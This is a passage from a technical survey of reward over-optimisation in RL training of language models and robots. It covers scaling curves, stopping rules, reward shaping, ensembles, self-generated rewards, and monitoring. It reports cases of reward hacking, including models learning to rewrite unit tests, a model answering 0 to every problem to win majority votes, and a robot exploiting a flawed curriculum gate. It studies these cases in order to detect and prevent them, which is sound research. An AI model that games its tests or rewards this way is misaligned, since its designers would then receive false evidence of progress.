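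Adding a KL penalty didn't improve J at any given KL divergence, so it acted like stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. PPO also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit that worked for one method may not suit the other.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They also used the PPO formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model during optimisation. Dividing the same distance among k successive reward models adds βd log k to J, or 1.24 for k = 2 at the peak above. This estimate assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gains from repeated retraining diminish.

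### Sudden drops as policies become more capable

Smooth curves are only useful for extrapolation if nothing changes abruptly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, looked for abrupt changes using nine proxy rewards in four environments: traffic control, a pandemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They mainly varied the size of the policy network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With five of the proxies, larger policies did worse at the task:

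| Environment | Flaw in the proxy reward | Drop in task reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Sudden |
| Traffic | Uses average speed in place of commuting time | Sudden |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Sudden |
| Pandemic | Ignores the political cost of restrictions | Sudden |
| Insulin dosing | Uses health risk in place of the cost of treatment | Gradual |

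When the proxy reward was average speed, small policies slowed the highway traffic a little so that cars could merge. Only policies above a certain size learned to block the on-ramp, the exploit described in the previous section. In the pandemic simulation, larger policies imposed restrictions before there were visible signs of infection. This kept both illness and average restrictions low but would have been unpopular.

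Pan and colleagues varied capability in other ways. More precise control of the cars lowered the task reward but left the proxy reward about the same. More testing for infections, which gave the policy better information, lowered the task reward slightly. In Riverraid, where the proxy penalised jerky movement too little, longer training raised the task reward at first and then lowered it.

These results seem to conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, who found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. But two sizes are too few to rule out a threshold, and a larger policy may be more dangerous only if it can carry out an exploit that a smaller one can't. The policy-size comparison also uses a separately trained policy for each point, so it doesn't show how suddenly J would fall within one run.

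More recent work has found abrupt changes within a run. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained two models on programming tasks where they could try to rewrite the tests. For about the first 10 steps, the models tried this and failed, then mostly attempted real solutions. After about step 25, they returned to rewriting the tests and succeeded. The pattern appeared in both models with all five random seeds. A designer who checked only at step 20 would have concluded that the problem had gone away.

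### A geometric stopping rule

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains the rise and fall of J geometrically. We can treat each policy's occupancy measure as a point, and these points form a solid with flat faces. Each reward corresponds to a fixed direction in this space. If the directions of h and r are less than 90 degrees apart, moving along h at first raises both H and J. Once the policy reaches a face, it can only raise H further by moving along that face, which may lower J.

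In the three-answer example, the solid is a triangle whose corners are the policies that always give A, B or C. Moving straight along h from the starting policy reduces B's share to zero, leaving A at 44% and C at 56%. J has then risen from 0.30 to 0.44. From this edge, the only way to raise H is to replace A with C, so J falls to zero. (The policy update in the earlier example took a different path, with a higher peak, because it changes common answers faster than rare ones.)

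The paper's stopping rule needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards. Training should stop as soon as

[H(next policy) − H(current policy)] / distance moved < ‖h‖ sin θ

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, leaving out any part that no policy can affect. If the policy moves at an angle φ to h, H rises by ‖h‖ cos φ per unit of distance. The angle between the policy's movement and the task reward could be as large as φ + θ, so J is certain to rise only if φ + θ is below 90 degrees, which means cos φ is greater than sin θ. With θ = 30 degrees, training stops when H is rising at less than half its maximum rate.

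The true angle in the three-answer example is 79 degrees, so the rule requires at least 98% of the maximum rate. The rate along the edge is only 33%, so training stops there. But a designer might estimate the angle from the correlation under the starting policy, which is 0.95. That gives an angle of 18 degrees and a threshold of 32%, so training would continue until the policy always gave C. The estimate is too low because the correlation gives C less weight than the common answers, while the true angle weights them equally.

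The paper tested the rule in grid worlds and other small artificial environments with randomly generated rewards. Without the rule, J rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented every fall, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. That is a large loss when about four in five experiments would have had no such fall, so the rule suits cases where a fall would be very harmful. The paper's Corollary 1 gives the correct inequality for implementing the rule, but the pseudocode reverses it.

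### Do the curves fit newer models?

The studies by Gao, Pan and their colleagues and the geometric experiments date from 2022 and 2023. This work was first extended to direct alignment, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula fitted win rates judged by GPT-4. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence for a rise and fall in win rate is stronger than the evidence for the formula's logarithmic term.

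Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the dose should depend on the amount of preference data. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters served as proxies. In their theory, the gain from M comparisons and a KL limit of K is at most

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

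where σ is the standard deviation of the task reward and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The KL limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. Using 500 times as many comparisons justifies about 6 more units of KL divergence. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit on the gain from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

The measured peaks fitted this well. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the square root is hard to confirm for that proxy. The theory explains why the gain levels off but not why J falls. Its proxy is the best possible estimate given the data, and optimising such an estimate never lowers the expected task reward. The experiments used best-of-n and reweighted samples, not trained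 policies.

Khalaf and colleagues found that best-of-n reduced the task reward more noticeably when the proxy had less training data or when 25% of its labels were wrong. In some cases the task reward fell from the start, so even a small amount of optimisation can be too much.

The task score still rises and then falls in policies trained in 2026, including those trained with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on rubrics, lists of criteria that a language model checks. On a separate medical benchmark, the task score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and later averaged 28.2%, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On a science benchmark, the task score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. In programming-related runs, *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that cheating began when the task reward levelled off for two Qwen models and when it dropped for two other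 models.

KL divergence can stay low while a model gets worse at its task. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal reasoning with GRPO got 50% of test questions right at step 15 but 33% at step 45, when the logged KL divergence was only 0.007. That test had just 84 questions, but on a set of 320, the final model's accuracy was 43 percentage points lower than before training. The logged KL divergence may be per token, as is common in training software, in which case the divergence for a whole answer would be hundreds of times larger. Designers should check which one their software reports before setting a limit.

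### Rewards that level off

Another approach is to reduce the benefit of very high scores. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose Preference as Reward (PAR), which compares each answer's score with that of a reference answer from the initial policy:

reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score − reference score)))

This reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the new answer. Raising the score from 0 to 1 above the reference adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from 3 to 6 adds only 0.05.

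The transformation doesn't change which answer scores highest. In the three-answer example, with B as the reference, the rewards for A, B and C become 0.73, 0.50 and 0.82. J now peaks at 0.84 instead of 0.79, because C's lead over A shrinks more than A's lead over B. But with enough training, the policy still ends up always giving C.

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through the data and compared its answers with the initial policy's, adjusting for length:

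| Reward used in training | Win rate against the initial policy |
| --- | --- |
| Unchanged score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped around its running average | 0.0% |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Average of five reward models' weights | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Clipping probably failed because its limits rose with the average score. The table reports results from the end of each run, and the KL penalty was weak, so it overstates the benefit for a designer who stops early. A stronger penalty or a fixed ceiling on the score also improved results. According to the paper, PAR does little for the best checkpoint. Its main advantage is that the designer has longer to stop training and still get a good policy. During a second pass, PAR's win rate held up while those of the next two methods declined.

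Fu and colleagues also found that the reward model's estimated preference tracked judged quality up to about 0.8 and became unreliable above that. They suggest stopping when the PAR reward levels off, which doesn't require checking performance on the task. This worked in their runs, but it can't detect errors that the reward model makes at ordinary scores.

PAR helped less with GRPO. For Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with unchanged scores and ended near 62% with PAR. For Qwen3-4B-Base, unchanged scores gave a slightly higher win rate than PAR, at 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues think PAR helps mainly by stabilising the value network, which GRPO doesn't have. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may also matter, because it magnifies the small differences that PAR leaves between high-scoring answers.

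### Combining several reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus λ times the variance. Suppose all five models give one answer 1.0, while another answer gets 1.6 from four models and −0.4 from the fifth. The second answer has the higher mean, 1.2, but it ranks below the first by lowest score, and also by the mean minus half the variance, which is 0.88 for the second answer and 1.0 for the first.

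With best-of-n, ensembles improved the final task score by about 30% over a single reward model, and by about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With wrong labels, averaging the ensemble's rewards still led to a decline in the score at high n, but the two cautious methods didn't. With PPO, the cautious methods alone only reduced the decline. Adding a KL penalty with weight 0.01 eliminated it without a noticeable loss of performance, whereas a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which substantially reduced performance.

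An ensemble can only help with errors that its members don't share. If all five models overrate long answers, their scores agree and the variance is low. Models trained from the same starting point on the same data probably share many errors. In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, averaging the weights of five models delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one reward model with three output layers, which needs less memory than three separate models, gave similar task scores.

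### Choosing a stopping point with few task checks

Early stopping can work better than a KL penalty if the designer has a good signal for when to stop. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), Llama2-7B had a higher win rate when a reward-hacking detector determined when to stop training than when training used a KL penalty. *EvalStop* (2026) stops runs when their scores on separate evaluations decline. In tests done only in simulation, 98% of the runs it flagged were over-optimised.

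A small set of trusted answers can also be used in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used a language model as the evaluator and gave it the correct answer for 1% of questions. This was enough to prevent a late collapse in accuracy. Questions used this way can't also serve as independent checks.

For a designer who can afford to have experts mark 500 answers right or wrong, the following procedure is reasonable:

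1. Save checkpoints throughout the run, and record the heuristic reward and the KL divergence for whole answers.
2. Pick five checkpoints, each with about twice the KL divergence of the one before. If the PPO curve holds and its peak lies within this range, the nearest checkpoint loses less than 2% of the peak gain. Move one of the five to any point where trouble seems likely. For programming tasks, *SimHack* (2026) predicted when detectable hacking would begin before the training run started, with a median error of 11.3%.
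3. Have experts mark the answers of the base policy and the five checkpoints to the same 60 questions, which uses 360 checks. If 20% of the marks differ between two checkpoints, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, compared with 9 if each had its own questions. This is enough to detect a fall like the one on the science benchmark, but not the 3-point fall on the medical one.
4. Choose the earliest checkpoint within one standard error of the best. Don't use an unchecked checkpoint between two good ones, since behaviour can change abruptly.
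5. Use the remaining 140 checks to compare the chosen checkpoint with the base policy on 70 new questions. The best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is. In *Autorubric* (2026), the validation score peaked at 0.795 at step 25 and fell to 0.629 by step 45, and the paper warns that the questions used to select the checkpoint can't independently confirm its quality.
6. Read some of the chosen checkpoint's highest-scoring answers as well. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the heuristic's accuracy on high-quality answers matters most for over-optimisation, and a random sample may contain few of them. Keep these out of the estimate of J, because they aren't a random sample.
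7. Repeat the checks after switching to a larger policy, giving it new tools or changing the reward, because the old stopping point may no longer be safe.

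## Training on signals the model produces itself

Checking answers takes a lot of work, whether experts do it or someone writes a program for it. A self-generated reward avoids this work by scoring the model using its own outputs, so a designer can train on questions that nobody has answered. But the reward doesn't measure whether those outputs are correct, so it helps only to the extent that the model's consistency across answers, or its confidence, already correlates with correctness.

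### Votes, confidence and entropy

For a majority-vote reward, the policy writes N answers to a question, and each answer y scores

h(y) = 1 if y gives the most common result among the N, and 0 otherwise

Confidence rewards use the probabilities that the model assigns while writing. Let pₜ be its probability distribution over the next token at position t, and let n be the length of the answer. The most direct version is the probability of the whole answer:

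h(y) = p₁(y₁) · p₂(y₂) · … · pₙ(yₙ)

Self-certainty, the reward behind INTUITOR, averages the KL divergence between pₜ and a uniform distribution U over all tokens, so it grows as the model's choices become more definite:

h(y) = (1/n) Σ KL(U ‖ pₜ)

An entropy reward penalises uncertainty about each token:

h(y) = −(1/n) Σ H(pₜ)

The entropy H is 0 when one token is certain and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely.

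### How voting locks in the first preference

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what repeated voting does to a single question. Under a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp(h/β) and rescales, as in the three-answer example. With votes, h is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for the rest. If the majority answer has probability p, a full update therefore gives

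p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Dividing p′ by 1 − p′ gives a simpler form:

p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p / (1 − p)

Each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor. That answer is then more likely to win the next vote, so its probability converges to 1. The formula doesn't depend on correctness, so this happens whether or not the initial majority answer is right.

Suppose the majority answer starts at 40% and each update doubles its odds (β ≈ 1.44). The last row gives the share of a correct answer that started close behind, at 35%:

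| Full updates | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority answer | 40% | 57% | 73% | 84% | 96% | 99.9% |
| Correct answer, if it isn't the majority | 35% | 25% | 16% | 9% | 3% | 0.1% |

If the majority answer is right, accuracy rises from 40% to nearly 100%. If it is wrong, accuracy falls from 35% to nearly zero.

The KL penalty in this derivation is relative to the current policy, which changes after every update. If it were relative to a fixed base policy, the odds of the majority answer could double only once, and its probability would stop at 57%. That protection is usually negligible because designers set β very low. At β = 0.001, a common setting, the odds could still grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰.

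The theorem also assumes that the same answer wins every vote. He and colleagues checked this by training on four questions separately, with 1,024 rollouts per vote. The leading answer never changed on any question, and its share rose from 7–15% to over 98% within 50 steps. But their ordinary training runs used only eight rollouts per vote. With eight votes, the 35% answer in the example would beat the 40% answer more than 40% of the time, so chance partly determines which answer the policy settles on.

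GRPO further encourages agreement, as *JURY-RL* (2026) points out. If 15 of 16 answers agree, each of them has an advantage of only +0.26, while the one that disagrees gets −3.87, even if it is the only correct one. Once all 16 agree, the question has no further direct effect on training.

### What happens in long runs

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, training on majority-vote rewards matched or beat training on true labels. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of rollouts, and performance eventually got worse under nearly every setting. When they combined the most stable settings, the policy still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

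In a comparison of five rewards, each with its own tuned settings, majority voting and self-certainty declined most slowly, and neither collapsed during the first pass through the data. The other three failed in ways that are easy to predict from their formulas.

The probability reward led to very short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer scores 0.35 and a 100-token answer scores about 0.00003. He et al. suggest dividing by length, but averaging a reward over tokens can favor long, repetitive answers. For example, if a 100-token solution has an average entropy of 0.5, adding 400 tokens of predictable repetition with an entropy of 0.01 each cuts the average to 0.11. Both token-averaged rewards, the entropy reward above and one based on the average log probability of the chosen tokens, led the policy to repeat itself.

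He and colleagues also trained on 25 problems one at a time, using the average log probability as the reward, to see whether training ever corrects a model that favors a wrong answer. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on only two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only raised the probability of the answer the model already favored.

Majority voting can also fail more completely. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority votes. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as the policy converged on a single output. In an example from step 846, the model answered 0 to different problems. Answering 0 every time guarantees agreement, so the model gets the full reward without working on the problem.

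Rahman and colleagues found that training on majority voting improved only a maths-specialised Qwen model, on both maths and science. Training on self-certainty collapsed in every setting they tried. This conflicts with the experiments by He and colleagues, in which it declined slowly. They tuned the settings for self-certainty separately but followed it for only one pass through the data.

### Where wrong votes stop cancelling

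The sharpening theorem treats each question separately, while a real update changes parameters that all questions share. The theorem can therefore be consistent with the finding by Wilson and colleagues that errors in majority votes mostly cancel across a large batch, even though the two seem to conflict.

Sharpening the answers to each question separately can't explain the collapse either. It would make accuracy settle at the share of questions whose first majority answer is right, which is usually higher than the accuracy of single answers, as it was in the PURE experiments. The theorem therefore predicts a rise and then a plateau, at least on the training questions, so He and colleagues go too far when they attribute the later fall to sharpening alone.

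In one experiment, they collected votes once on 1,024 questions and then made 1,024 updates without refreshing them. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum, while accuracy on all three competition benchmarks fell to zero. Greater consistency alone doesn't explain this drop, because a policy that had only become more consistent would still have solved the problems it usually got right.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) offers an explanation that fits both findings. Some parameters move all answers in the same direction, such as towards a particular format or number. Every question can contribute to updating these parameters, while a parameter that matters for only one question is updated by that question alone. In the paper's experiments, removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back. Collapse was also worse with larger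 training sets and with base models whose outputs were more random.

A made-up example shows why the size of the training set matters. Suppose that each training step on a question moves that question's own parameter by 1 and a shared preference for the answer 0 by 0.01. After one pass through 32 questions, each question's own parameter has moved by 1 and the shared preference by only 0.32. After one pass through 512 questions, the shared preference has moved by 5.12. More training steps don't change the ratio between the two. In a small set, the policy can reach agreement on each question before the shared preference becomes strong, and questions with unanimous answers no longer move either parameter.

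The two accounts describe different phases of training. Wilson and colleagues studied only the start, when wrong votes were still uncorrelated, and their result explains why early gains are close to those from true labels. The collapse happens hundreds of steps later, after a shared preference has made the errors correlated. Sharpening occurs throughout training, first making single answers more consistent and later removing the variety that might have let other answers win the vote.

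*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) therefore blocks the update on the final answer's tokens, so that the reward changes only the reasoning before them. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, this prevents the policy from converging on one answer for every input. A policy could presumably still learn reasoning that always leads to the same answer, so a designer should check for that separately.

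### When random rewards raise scores

An early gain from a self-generated reward doesn't prove that the reward contains useful information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that carried less and less information about correctness. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500:

| Reward | When an answer earns 1 | Gain in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
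| True labels | It is correct | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | It matches the most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 |
| Wrong labels | It matches a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | At random, half the time | 21.4 |
| Format | It contains a non-empty answer box | 13.8 |

Training with random rewards produced nearly three quarters of the gain from training with true labels. But on Llama and OLMo models, rewards unrelated to correctness almost never helped and often lowered accuracy.

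Shao and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the Qwen model's existing tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before training, it did so in 65% of answers, although it couldn't run the code. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% fits the overall accuracy of 49.4%.) Training on any of the rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more, although this share later fell when the model was trained with true labels.

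If accuracy with and without code stayed the same, raising the share of answers that use code from 65% to 95% would add about 10 points, roughly half the gain from random rewards. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" added 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 19 points because that model did worse with code. But increased use of code doesn't fully explain the gain. When Shao and colleagues rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python, the gain on MATH-500 was as large as before.

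#### Clipping

It is still unclear how a random reward can consistently strengthen one habit. Its average advantage is zero for every answer, so the updates should cancel out over time. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which GRPO shares with PPO. The usual upper limit is 1.2 times a token's old probability. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches that limit at 0.012, but one with a probability of 0.9 never does, because no probability can exceed 1. Random updates therefore slightly favour what the model already tends to write. With clipping turned off, random rewards produced no reliable gain over 650 steps. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of the paper, but they present clipping bias as the explanation in the 2026 revision.

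Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got the opposite result with the same model and training data. Their runs often improved without clipping, and some runs with clipping got worse. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping, and conclude that clipping can't supply a meaningful signal.

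That calculation is weaker evidence than the runs. Under random rewards, the ordinary part changes direction randomly at each step, so its total grows with the square root of the number of steps, while a consistent bias grows in direct proportion. The total from a bias one seventeenth as large would therefore match it after about 300 steps, which is how long Shao and colleagues trained. Both groups report that results without clipping vary a lot between runs. They also used different prompts, and this model is very sensitive to prompts. The evidence so far doesn't settle whether clipping matters.

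#### Memorised test problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test problems. When given the first 60% of each problem, the model completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

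They then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards improved accuracy steadily, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. Shao and colleagues found a similar pattern. Random and wrong labels each added 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME competition. On the 2025 competition, whose problems are newer than the model's training data, rewards other than true labels changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

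This is good evidence that memorised problems inflate the gains, but Wu and colleagues go too far in saying that their results rule out mathematical skill as the cause. Long decimal arithmetic differs from competition maths in more than its novelty, and the habits that help with one may not help with the other. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the memorised answers inside the network and identifies layers that seem to trigger them. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also be true of a question the model had learned to solve without recalling the answer.

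#### Prior skill

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training questions. In a run without clipping, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B didn't improve as much, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model stopped improving reliably when its training questions were harder. Memorisation alone therefore doesn't guarantee a gain, but the Llama result doesn't rule it out, since Chen and colleagues say that the model's base and teacher also show signs of having seen MATH-500.

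Their mathematical argument doesn't explain the gains. For a group of G answers of which c are correct, they define damage as the advantage that correct answers lose because the rewards are random. On average it is

c(G − c)/G

For G = 16 answers, of which c are correct, c(G − c)/G is 4 when c = 8 and 1.75 when c = 14. The paper concludes that random rewards harm stronger models less. But c(G − c)/G is also the total advantage that the correct answers would have had under true rewards, and random rewards remove all of it on average, whatever the model's skill. Stronger models lose less only because they had less to gain from true rewards. The formula may explain why their accuracy fluctuates less, but not why it rises.

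These explanations are partly compatible. The model already has memorised solutions and useful habits, such as writing code, that training can bring out, and clipping or chance may determine whether training with random rewards does so. A designer testing a self-generated reward on a Qwen model should therefore include a run with random rewards, use test problems newer than the model, and repeat the experiment on another model family.

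### When these signals are usable

The evidence for training on signals the model produces itself is strongest for small training sets. A study by He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but sets of 512 or more led to reward hacking. Across three random seeds, training collapsed in every run with 512 problems and in none with 32. KL divergence from the base policy was only about twice as high with 512 problems as with 32, so monitoring it would have given little warning of the collapse.

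Self-generated rewards suit test-time training, where the policy trains on the same unlabelled questions it has to answer. Training on the 40 problems of a 2023 competition improved accuracy on them and on AIME 2024 without a collapse. But if only the answers to those 40 problems matter, a majority vote over the model's sampled answers may do nearly as well. Training is more worthwhile when the model will answer many similar questions and sampling several answers to each would take too much compute.

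Training on a small set can prevent collapse even when the labels are wrong. In another run, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, the majority answer was still wrong on all 32, yet accuracy on two other competitions had improved. Since the labels were wrong, this gain probably came from behaviors the model already had, as with the spurious rewards. The gain may not carry over to other model families.

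Preparing the model first can help. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 maths problems with full written reasoning, after which training with majority voting as the reward improved its accuracy. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions didn't lead to this improvement. Gains were largest when the model had also been trained on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before fine-tuning. This is a lot of preparation for a method meant to save on labels, but a designer can reuse the prepared model for many tasks.

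The collapse-step test, proposed by He and colleagues, compares base models before a full training run. They train each model briefly on majority votes with aggressive settings and record the step at which reward accuracy, the share of vote rewards that match the true rewards, falls below 1%. Across seven models, those that took more steps to fall below 1% gained more from later training on true labels. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training runs.

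The test needs true labels to measure reward accuracy as He et al. define it, although they say it needs none. A few hundred labelled questions would probably be enough. The evidence is also weaker than a sample of seven models suggests, because three collapsed by step 22 and the other four lasted until at least step 112. The correlation may mostly reflect the difference between these two groups. The test is for choosing a model, not for deciding when to stop training, since a policy whose reward accuracy is below 1% has already failed.

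For longer runs, the reward needs information from outside the model's own vote. *Co-RL* (2026) trains several models together and gives each one labels from another's majority vote. In its analysis of two models with two possible answers, a model improves if its partner's vote is more likely to be right than wrong. Exchanging labels stops a model from confirming its own mistakes, but two models that are usually wrong will still make each other worse.

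A model's check of its own answer is a more informative reward when checking is easier than finding the answer. He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote expressions and then judged, in response to a separate prompt, whether each one reached the target. Reward accuracy dipped at around step 200, as the policy found expressions that its own checks wrongly accepted, and then recovered. Accuracy on new puzzles rose well above that of a policy trained on the average log probability. An instruction-tuned model improved from over 60% to over 80% with either of two checking prompts, while the base model succeeded with only one. He and colleagues class this as an external reward, but the same model does the checking, so the reward should be trusted only where the check is as simple as this arithmetic.

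*JURY-RL* uses the policy's votes to select a candidate answer, then rewards that answer only if it passes an external check by formal proof. A wrong answer can therefore win the vote without the policy learning to repeat it. The method also needs only one check per question instead of one per rollout.

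## Detecting and correcting divergence

Every training run logs the heuristic return, but it rises both when the policy improves at the task and when it finds an exploit. To tell the two apart, a designer has to record other quantities and know how each can mislead.

### What to record during training

The most direct way to detect divergence is to compare the heuristic return with a measure of task performance that plays no part in the training reward. Most runs can include only a few of these comparisons, but a program can log other, more easily measured quantities at every step. A sudden change in one of these quantities is a reason to make the next comparison early.

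| Quantity | Change that should prompt a check | Possible harmless cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer length | A quick rise or fall with no change in accuracy | Harder or easier questions in the batch |
| Repetition | Repeated phrases within an answer, or the same final answer to many questions | A required format |
| Entropy | A fast drop | The policy has learned the task and become sure of its answers |
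| Visited states | More time in situations that the base policy rarely reached | A new skill that needs new situations |

Entropy is the hardest of these to interpret. A policy that always answers correctly and one that always answers 0 both have an entropy near zero. Counting the different final answers across a batch distinguishes the two. If 256 questions have 180 different correct answers and the policy gives only 40 different ones, at least 140 of its answers are wrong. When the correct answers are unknown, the number of different answers from the base policy is a rough substitute for the number of different correct answers.

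Answer length is more useful when logged separately for each type of question. In Vollmer's language model, training mostly on short formatting tasks also shortened the answers to science questions, and an overall average could have hidden that.

ORPO trains a classifier to tell the states the new policy visits from those the base policy visits. The classifier can serve as an alarm even in a run without a penalty, and the rollouts it most confidently assigns to the new policy are worth reading.

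People can read only a small fraction of the rollouts, so the ones they read should include the highest-scoring, which the next update will make more common. At the start of the three-answer example, a random sample of ten answers has only about a 10% chance of including C, but the ten highest-scoring answers out of 1,000 will usually be mostly C.

Once a reader has spotted a suspicious behaviour, a program can often label it in every rollout and average the advantage of the rollouts that contain it. The covariance formula then predicts what the next small update will do to its frequency f:

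Δf ≈ η · f · (average advantage of rollouts with the behaviour)

Suppose that 2% of rollouts edit a test file and that their average advantage is +0.8. If η is 0.1, the share grows by 8% per update, so at first it doubles about every nine updates. This growth is visible long before 2% of rollouts can affect the average return. The formula is only a rough guide because it ignores the parameters that different answers share. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and reports tests of it on several training pipelines.

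### When the evaluation itself is wrong

A held-out measure is also a stand-in for what the designer wants, and it can be wrong even if nobody trains on it. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) gives several examples from training a simulated humanoid robot to stand, walk and lift a leg.

After Bora removed a penalty on turning the waist, the robot held its waist at the 45-degree limit on every step. Every logged statistic looked better for this policy than for the one Bora later trained to correct the problem. The average reward was 27.4, against 25.7 for the corrected policy, and the robot fell in 2.8% of runs, against 5.3%. Even the fall rate, a reasonable task measure for a walking robot, was lower for the worse policy. A plot of each joint's position would have revealed the problem immediately.

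Bora made a second mistake in testing the robot's balance. The program reset many simulated robots at the same moment, let them walk for a fixed time and then pushed them all, so every robot was at the same point in its stride when it was pushed. A push of 0.5 m/s from one side knocked over 88% of the robots, while a push of 2.0 m/s from the same side knocked over only 50%. Adding more robots wouldn't have helped, because they would all have been at that same point.

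Bora fixed the test by pushing each robot at a random time within a one-second window, which is longer than one step cycle. Walking robots then fell 3%, 27%, 35% and 47% of the time for pushes of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 m/s. An apparent difference between left and right also disappeared. Testing a language model on thousands of questions with a single prompt template has a similar weakness, which can be fixed by varying the template.

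Averages caused another failure, in the rule that decided when to make the leg-lifting task harder. The rule, called a curriculum gate, raised the difficulty whenever the average error in joint position was below 0.25 radians. The average covered about ten joints and the whole motion. The hip that was supposed to lift the leg missed its target by 59 degrees, or 1.03 radians. If it did so for 30% of the motion, this added only

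1.03 × 0.3 / 10 ≈ 0.03 radians

to the average. For the hip alone to fail the check, it would have had to miss by over 8 radians, which is more than a full turn. The robot kept both feet on the ground, and the gate raised the difficulty seven times at the fastest pace its settings allowed.

A gate that has never blocked an increase in difficulty provides no information about the skill, so Bora recommends logging how often it blocks one. A better gate uses the largest error among the joints that the motion moves. It also requires the lifted foot to carry almost no weight and reach a minimum height.

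Randomness in training can distort a measurement too. PPO adds noise to the robot's actions to make it explore. During training, the foot seemed to reach 61–69% of its target height, but only because the noise tipped it onto its toe. Without noise, the robot didn't lift its foot at all. Designers should therefore evaluate a policy with the settings it will use in deployment, including the sampling temperature for a language model.

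A correct measurement can support a wrong conclusion. One of Bora's programs reported the largest push that caused no falls in at least one direction and used it as evidence about pushes in every direction. The result did not show the 38% fall rate in another direction.
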